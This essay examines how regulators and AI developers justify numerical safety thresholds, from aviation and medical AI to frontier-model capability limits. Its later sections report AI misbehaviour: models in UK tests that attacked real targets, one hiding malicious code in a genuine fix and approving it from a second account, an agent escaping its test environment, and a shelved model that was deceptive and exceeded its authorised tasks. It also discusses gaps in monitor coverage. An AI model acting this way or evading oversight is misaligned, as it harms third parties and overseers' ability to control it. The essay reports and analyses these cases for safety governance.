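The first two steps are based on accident records, but the guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each only just met the target, system failures would cause one serious accident per million flight hours, ten times the intended rate.

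Testing can't confirm a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. But if a single fault that disables both channels occurs once in 100 million hours, the pair misses the target by a factor of ten.

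Engineers don't attempt this calculation for software. The aviation standard DO-178 instead specifies how thoroughly developers must plan, review and test a program, based on how serious its failure would be. According to Levy and Perl, nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under this standard.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, can be reconciled with that record because the software did what its designers had specified. A faulty reading from one sensor made it push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it. Boeing had therefore classed the failure in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times the rate allowed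 for a catastrophic one. The billion-hour target was strict enough, but Boeing never applied it to this failure because it was wrong about how pilots would respond.

### Tolerable risk of death in Britain

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, starts from risks that people already run. It developed its risk levels for nuclear power stations and extended them to other hazards in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

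| One person's annual risk of death | HSE's position |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable, except for unusual groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable |
| Between these limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The limit for workers was close to the risk that the most exposed groups faced in dangerous industries such as mining. HSE made the limit ten times stricter for members of the public, because other people impose the risk on them. This stricter limit was also close to the risk of dying on British roads in the 1980s, when road accidents killed more than 5,000 people a year.

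These comparisons show what risks people put up with, which are not quite the risks they would agree to. A worker who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death at work every year for 40 years has about a 4% chance of dying there. The comparisons also go out of date. About 1,600 people a year now die on British roads, or roughly 1 in 40,000, so the same reasoning would give a limit for the public about four times stricter.

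HSE says the upper limits rarely decide a case. Most risks fall in the middle band, where an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a £1 million valve would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over a plant's lifetime, or £5 million per death prevented. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the cost is two and a half times the benefit. HSE has never fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so most decisions depend on judgement, and the operator has to argue its case.

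### Clinical need and the first autonomous diagnosis

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, blood vessel damage that can lead to blindness. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. The FDA pointed out that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year.

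Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the program, and colleagues reported the trial in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics and compared the program's results with those of an expert centre that used better photographs and additional scans. The goals were set before the trial began.

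| | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients it refers) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of other patients it clears) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

These results include a correction for how the researchers recruited patients. In the raw counts, the program referred 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. It therefore missed 25 patients and sent 65 to a specialist unnecessarily.

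The sensitivity goal limits how many patients with the disease are missed and go untreated, while the specificity goal limits how many specialist appointments are taken up by false alarms. The 85% figure also looked reasonable compared with human performance, since in some earlier studies eye doctors who examined patients directly had detected only about a third of cases.

Clinical need is a good reason to authorise such a program, but it doesn't justify 85% in particular. Suppose 1,000 people have the disease and half of them see a specialist who never misses it, so the specialists find 500 cases. If the program reaches 900 of the same 1,000 people at their ordinary clinic, it finds more than 500 cases as long as its sensitivity is above 56%. By this argument alone, the FDA could have accepted a much less sensitive program. But the 500 people who already see a specialist would lose by switching,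 because at a sensitivity of 87.2% the program would miss 64 of them. The right limit therefore depends on whether the program adds examinations or replaces them.

The FDA's 85% requirement for sensitivity was also less demanding than it looks, because it applied to the measured result. The required statistical test only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%. The trial did so comfortably, but the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true value could be below 85%. To show with 95% confidence that true sensitivity was at least 85%, a trial with the same measured sensitivity would have needed about 890 patients with the disease instead of 198.

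### As good as a careful driver

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, with support from the United States, China, the European Union and Japan, among others. The forum approved two sets of rules because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) also covers countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

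UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 is taking longer. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. GTR 26 also needs further action. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each country decides how much of such a regulation to put into its own law. (NHTSA is the US road safety agency.)

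Both require an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them after release. They also need a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

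Some numbers remain, such as a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in an annex. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes an amendment that removed the brackets around this figure, which suggests that the negotiators had settled on it. The January 2026 draft of GTR 26 also contained an implicit zero, since it said that the car's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". But a braking threshold doesn't determine how safe the car must be overall, and a rule against causing collisions leads to disputes about whether the car caused a particular one.

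The older Regulation 157 gave manufacturers two simulated drivers with exact reaction times but didn't explain the values for one of them. The new rules leave more of the comparison to manufacturers. Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver. They may use a reference driver, a list of good driving behaviours or a combination, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement using quite different definitions of a competent and careful driver.

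### Why Britain rejected a numerical target

The UK government faced the same choice when it drafted safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes the careful and competent driver as the standard. Some respondents had asked for a number instead, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of drivers.

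The department's main objection was a lack of data, because Britain has no large fleet of self-driving cars and small trials can't produce statistically significant results. British roads have about one death per 200 million vehicle miles, so by the zero-failure formula a manufacturer would need about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse. A trial of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years. Collision statistics also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car, and their reliability varies between police forces.

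These objections are strong against a target for deaths but weaker against a target for minor collisions, which are far more common. However, a car with few minor collisions could still have a rare and deadly fault.

The department argues that a "careful and competent" standard is stricter than an average-driver standard, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. How much stricter depends on how many crashes those people cause. If they did 5% of the driving and had 30% of the crashes, the remaining drivers would have 70% of the crashes in 95% of the miles, a rate 26% below average. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes on city streets would far exceed that standard.

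Several respondents wanted a higher standard for this reason. The department replied that nobody had defined one, that it would go beyond the UN rules, and that it could delay cars that would save lives. Such a delay would be a real drawback. But the lack of a definition is almost as much a problem for the department's own standard, careful and competent driving, since the department found that no clear definition of that had emerged either. It plans to judge cars by behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

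### Which people, and which risks?

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) warned that a manufacturer of automated valet parking could base its acceptance criteria on a comparison with human drivers that uses national accident data that are decades old and cover different kinds of vehicle. Driving has become safer since then, so a system that matched the old figures could make today's roads more dangerous. ETSC wanted the criteria to use recent data for the same service and area, and to require more safety than today's driving provides.

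Lowering the average risk can also shift risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths, 70 among people in cars and 30 among pedestrians. Automated cars reduce deaths in cars to 30 but raise pedestrian deaths to 45. Total deaths fall by a quarter, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, are 50% more likely to die. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* discusses a recommendation by the UK's Law Commission to avoid such transfers to vulnerable groups. The British draft principles prohibit a disproportionate increase in risk for any group but don't quantify "disproportionate".

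The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US industry, supported GTR 26 but complained that the human-driver standard "lacks objective measurement criteria" and that there is no benchmark for when a manufacturer has done enough validation. The group raised this because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so US law requires objective standards. Manufacturers can't certify a vehicle against a human driver if the standard doesn't define that driver. But the group also called the detailed requirements for simulations too prescriptive.

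Regulators are still working on these gaps. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 driving study. It scored how well each sign separates crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the car ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832. A score of 0.832 means that a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving would look more dangerous than a randomly chosen crash about one time in six. Such signs are good enough to monitor a fleet, but someone still has to choose the value that triggers action.

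### A hundred patients, then five hundred

A regulator who can't justify a final number may start with close supervision and relax it as evidence arrives. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. The table lists these and adds what a perfect record would show by the end of each.

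| Patients | Physician's role | Rate of harmful prescriptions that a perfect record rules out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Above 3% |
| 101–500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Above 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

If the AI makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 patients, there is a 10% chance that one will appear among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500. In the last stage, a physician who checked 20 prescriptions a week would take almost a year, on average, to come across one.

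This is weak evidence of safety, but the pilot also limits the possible harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Most mistakes would cause irritation or give the patient an ineffective cream, though doctors avoid some acne creams during pregnancy. A failure rate of 0.6% may be tolerable here but would be far too high for a drug such as warfarin, where a wrong dose can kill. Another state or company shouldn't copy the figures of 100 and 500 without also copying the short list.

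When evidence is gathered in stages, moving to the next stage should depend on what the reviews found as well as on the number of patients, because a patient count measures only experience. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row will probably review the next one less carefully. A stronger test would have the physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. The state still has to decide which error rate would end the pilot.

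### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including many medical programs, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define that level. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

In the Act, accuracy means how well a system does its job, not just the percentage of correct answers. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four value judgements involved in assessing accuracy: which measures to use, how to weigh them against each other, which data to test on, and where to set the threshold. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose that 20 people in a population of 10,000 have it.

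| Program | Melanomas found | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Program A | 16 of 20 | 200 | 98.0% |
| Program B | 18 of 20 | 500 | 95.0% |

The useless program has the highest share of correct answers and Program B the lowest. Ranking them by sensitivity reverses the order. Someone choosing between A and B must decide whether finding two more cancers is worth 300 more false alarms, or 150 for each cancer. That depends on what a false alarm leads to, such as a quick second look or a biopsy that leaves a scar.

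The choice of test data can make a performance figure misleading. If nearly all the test photographs show light skin, a sensitivity of 90% may not hold for people with darker skin. The regulator sets the threshold last. Requiring 85% sensitivity would reject system A and accept system B, while allowing at most 300 false alarms would do the opposite.

Developers must list their measures in the technical documentation, explain why they are appropriate, and report accuracy for the relevant groups of people. In most cases they may assess their own compliance. European standards bodies are writing a standard on accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and leave the value judgements to developers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies. This seems likely because one standard would have to cover both melanoma software and programs that sort job applications.

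### A failure rate set in public

Levy and Perl want a public authority, rather than the developer, to set the threshold before anyone runs the tests. They compare this with a speed limit. No speed is perfectly safe, so a society that sets a limit accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. They would put the number and the reasons for it on record so that the people affected could contest them. After a major update, the developer would have to repeat the test against the same number.

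The strength of this proposal is that a developer could no longer choose a threshold to suit its results. But Levy and Perl don't specify how the authority should arrive at the number, which they regard as a matter of governance. Their own example shows why that matters. For the camera of an automatic emergency brake they adopt aviation's 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among causes:

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ ≤ permitted failure rate

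Here each *p* is the failure rate under one condition, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise, and each *w* is the share of time the car spends in that condition. If the permitted overall rate is 10⁻⁶, for example, a car that faces glare 5% of the time could fail at a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ in glare, which would use up 40% of the permitted rate.

The division is sensible, but the total comes from aviation. It was based on aircraft accident records and a guess of 100 failure conditions, and neither applies to a car's brakes. If cars average 30 mph, British roads have about 1.5 deaths per 10 million hours of driving. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is 150 times lower. That may be the right limit for brakes, but it needs an argument based on cars.

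The number is also out of reach of the proposed test. Levy and Perl suggest calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can be from the true value. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence it gives:

n = ln(1/0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At 1,000 images a second, that would take about 73 million years. The zero-failure formula needs far fewer tests, 4.6 billion, but they would have to be independent hours of driving, not altered copies of the same pictures. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and leave full validation to later work. The method looks more practical for limits of around one in 1,000. It has less support from aviation than they suggest, since aviation regulators don't certify software by measuring its failure rate.

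### A fixed number or the developer's argument?

A fixed number applies equally to all competitors, and outsiders can check whether a product meets it. It also removes the temptation for developers to lower their own threshold after a disappointing test and find reasons afterwards, which they might do without noticing. If developers write both the threshold and the argument for it, the regulator needs enough expertise to find the weak step in a long safety case written by people who know the product much better.

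The case for relying on the developer's argument is that a general number can be wrong for most of the products it covers. A sensitivity of 85% may be fine for a program that checks patients' eyes every year but dangerous for one that looks for strokes. Numbers in law are also slow to change. The limits for fuel cladding were still in force in 2026, twelve years after the NRC proposed replacing them. And a developer who has to meet a number may stop looking for dangers that it doesn't measure.

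The FDA's eye-disease case suggests a way to get most of both advantages. The goals applied to one product and one use, and were set before anyone saw the results. This worked because the disease was common among the patients, experts could establish the right answer, and 900 patients were enough. Where these conditions hold, regulators have little excuse for not setting a number. Deaths caused by self-driving cars are too rare in any trial to meet these conditions. For those cars, a regulator could set numbers for more frequent events, such as minor collisions or near misses, and rely on a safety case and monitoring for the rest. Regulators should still require developers to commit to their own thresholds before testing.

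### What a written justification should contain

Anyone who sets an acceptance limit should be able to write down:

- the harm that the limit is meant to prevent, and which error it guards against if it is "conservative";
- every step from the evidence to the number, with guesses marked as guesses, as EASA does with its 100 failure conditions;
- where any borrowed number came from, and why the original reasons still apply;
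- the people and conditions that the limit covers, with separate results for groups that could do worse than average;
- for a comparison with humans, which humans, doing what, and how old the data are;
- whether the measured result or the pessimistic end of its interval has to meet the limit, and how many cases the test needs;
- what the developer expects pilots, drivers or doctors to do when the system fails, and the evidence that they will;
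- what a somewhat stricter or laxer limit would cost in missed faults, false alarms and delay;
- who chose the number, whether they chose it before seeing the results, and whether they gain if the product passes;
- which findings would tighten the limit or withdraw the product, and when someone will next review it.

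## Thresholds set early for the most capable AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models could supply little of that list. The harms they worry about most, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, have not happened, so there are no accident records like those behind aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. Most developers therefore set limits on a model's abilities, which they can test. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or stop work on it.

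The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. To test for this, researchers can ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

Such a test measures only part of the risk. Suppose ten people a year try to make a weapon and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A model that triples this chance raises the expected number of successes from 0.001 to 0.003 a year. If 1,000 people a year try, the same model raises it from 0.1 to 0.3. The added risk is 100 times greater in the second case, but the test result is the same.

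Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Some researchers would rather define thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm, but Raman and colleagues answer that estimates for rare catastrophes may be too uncertain to give a clear threshold. Yet a developer who uses capability thresholds still accepts some level of risk, without saying how much. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that organisations in other fields usually set their criteria for acceptable risk first and then compare their risk analysis with them.

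### How large a buffer?

Like the investigation limit for a valve, the warning level has to lie below the dangerous level, with a buffer between them that leaves time to act. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test could therefore undergo a fourfold increase before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

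The buffer has to cover progress between tests, the time needed to build safeguards, and the amount by which a test may underestimate the model:

warning level = dangerous level − progress per month × (months between tests + months to build safeguards) − underestimate

Suppose the dangerous level is 100 points on some scale, models gain 2 points a month, tests are three months apart, safeguards take two months to put in place, and a test may read 4 points too low. The warning level should then be 100 − 2 × (3 + 2) − 4, or 86.

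If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the warning level should be 76. A developer who keeps it at 86 could measure a model just below 86 and, three months later, have one that scores 98 but has a real ability of 102. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A buffer that was adequate in 2024 may therefore be too small now.

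### What the frameworks measure

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 relies more on flexibility and a "strong argument" than on firm commitments. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and senior executives and the board can veto big advances in capability. The August 2026 report covers four dangers: models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, and the automation of research. For automated research, the company tracks how much AI speeds up AI development. The warning has to come early because a model that speeds up the development of its successors also leaves less time to build safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds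 for automated research and new weapons since the previous report.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it helps a novice make a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. Keeping that baseline fixed prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. High therefore serves as a warning for Critical, although the framework does not specify how far apart the two levels are.

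Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, these include the ability to give attackers enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale, and the ability to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The company sets a lower "alert threshold" for each level it tests for, which should be triggered if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy uses the same reasoning.

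The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and all three companies signed it. The Code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for improvements after testing, tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that somebody gets around. The Code does not specify the size of the margin, so two developers could comply with very different ones.

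### The case for very low thresholds

A conservative capability threshold is set low to avoid missing a dangerous model. Raman and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, with margins wide enough to cover uncertainty in both the risk estimates and the safeguards.

The case for setting thresholds early is strong because capability tests mostly underestimate what a model can do. A pressure switch, by comparison, can drift in either direction. A tester who spends a week with a model may get it to complete 40% of the dangerous tasks, while a determined group with better tools and more time may get it to complete 60%. People seldom do worse with more effort. A model can also improve after the test, without any new training, when someone connects it to better software.

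The two errors also have unequal costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm if the developer releases it without safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards on a harmless model. Safeguards are worthwhile, assuming they work, if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If the harm from a dangerous model would be 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, they are worth applying whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 0.1%. A developer should therefore apply them until it can show that the danger is very unlikely, rather than wait for evidence that the model is dangerous.

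### The case against

By the same arithmetic, almost every new model qualifies at a threshold of 0.1%. The threshold then hides changes in capability, as would any criterion that every model fails, so a successor that is twice as capable gets the same label.

The developer then has to judge how much more protection the stronger model needs. In Anthropic's August report, for example, the company's best tests of research ability had become too easy for the models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence.

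Strict limits also cause problems that are easier to see than the harm they prevent. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company's filters for dangerous biology also block much legitimate work. Biologists joke about the filters, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. After a year without an attack, someone in the company will ask whether the filters need to be so strict, and the lack of an attack won't show whether they worked or were never needed.

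Pressure like this may lead developers to revise their limits. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that version 3.0 of the company's policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. OpenAI's framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This does not prove that low thresholds caused the revisions, since competition would give developers a reason to loosen any limit that delays a product.

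A fairly simple remedy for the first objection is to add a higher threshold, as the EU Code does by requiring that one tier lie beyond the current model. A higher threshold helps less with the problem of judgment, because someone has to devise a test for the new tier before models reach it.

### Biology: safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It had ruled out that need for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. In one of its trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 25% with only the internet and about 63% when they also had the model. Two months later OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology, without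 definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

A later experiment suggests that models of that generation were probably less useful in a laboratory than on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling the separate tasks gave an estimate of 1.4 times the success rate with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

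The models may therefore have been below the threshold in 2025, which would make the precaution a false alarm. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had since seen concerning results in its biology trials and blocked potential attempts at misuse. He was defending the company's record, but if his account is right, the warning was useful because safeguards were already in place when stronger models arrived.

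From May 2025 to April 2026, however, a setting switched off the biology filters for the contractors who rate Anthropic's models, according to ai.rud.is. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges without the filters. The setting also stopped the filters from logging anything suspicious, so nobody noticed for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse in the 62 flagged conversations that were not deliberate tests.

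By the zero-failure formula, finding no misuse among 50,000 people rules out a rate above about 1 in 17,000, if the search would have found every case. This is little help in judging the threshold, because the contractors had been vetted and were doing paid work, and even one serious attempt could be too many. The episode does show a weakness in the whole approach, because the low threshold led Anthropic to require a safeguard but gives no protection when that safeguard is off.

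### Cyberattacks: a precaution without a threshold

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Its tests had shown a large increase in the models' ability to attack computer systems. Until stronger safeguards were ready, it gave access only to selected partners, who used the models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Amodei estimated that the company lost a large part of a several-month lead because of the delay.

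Later tests supported the decision. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It turned off the usual safeguards and deliberately gave the models internet access. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to a public software project, then used a second account to approve it.

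These runs show what the models could do without safeguards, and therefore why safeguards had to come first, but not how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. The evidence of real danger is still better here than in biology.

Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for cyberattacks, so the best-supported precaution in this period was a judgment that no published limit required. Supporters of flexibility can count this in their favour. It is also a reason to worry about relying on judgment, because a company under more pressure could have released the models in February without breaking its own rules.

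### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

The July tests also affected Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) had called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised the rating to "low" as a precaution, although Anthropic acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

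The report makes three linked claims: that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other forms of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

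Part of the reviewers' doubt concerned Anthropic's monitoring. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think it was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even the published figures show limited coverage. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the higher rating all occurred in a type of traffic of which one monitor checked only 0.2%. If each incident leaves one record, the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of checking it, and it would take about 350 such incidents to have an even chance of catching at least one.

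For this review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so neither their agreement that risk was low nor their criticism is based on deep access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating itself. Working safeguards may still protect people when a somewhat stronger model arrives, but an argument based on limited capabilities no longer holds once those capabilities grow. That argument also depends on tests that can detect the growth.

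METR had better access for its study of automated research, and the results are less reassuring. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that they had crossed it.

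The two findings are compatible. A model should cross a warning threshold while the risk is still low, and if that happened here, the threshold was set correctly. But the warning came late. Just over 16 weeks passed between 15 July and METR's review, and if the pace of progress had doubled, the models advanced about as far in that time as they once would have in 32 weeks. The saturated tests had not settled the question, so METR had to measure the pace of development itself. A low threshold gives an early warning only if someone can tell promptly that a model has crossed it.

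### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A model's behaviour can also make it unacceptable, regardless of its capabilities. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

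This is the clearest case so far of a developer withholding a finished model because it failed a test of behaviour. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks, which is better evidence that the standard was binding than any wording in a framework. Outsiders would need to know the limit and both models' scores to judge whether GPT-6.2 was better or had passed an easier test.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals, conceal obstacles from users or exceed their permissions. OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Even so, models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing versions. But a fixed acceptance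 limit depends on the absolute rate measured in tests, which is harder to trust.

### A limit on prediction

A developer's own thresholds do not bind its rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. In September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost".

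The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. They then test it on *N* tokens it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for its internal code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The middle column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

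| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Not yet reached; OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

Unlike a benchmark, on which every model eventually gets full marks, this measure stays useful as models improve. It may also correlate with dangers nobody has thought to test for. But Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so a limit on loss is connected even less directly to a known harm than a capability threshold is.

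Pachocki also points out that some of the text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor is 0.60, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while a step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove almost half. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would therefore allow larger and larger advances in ability.

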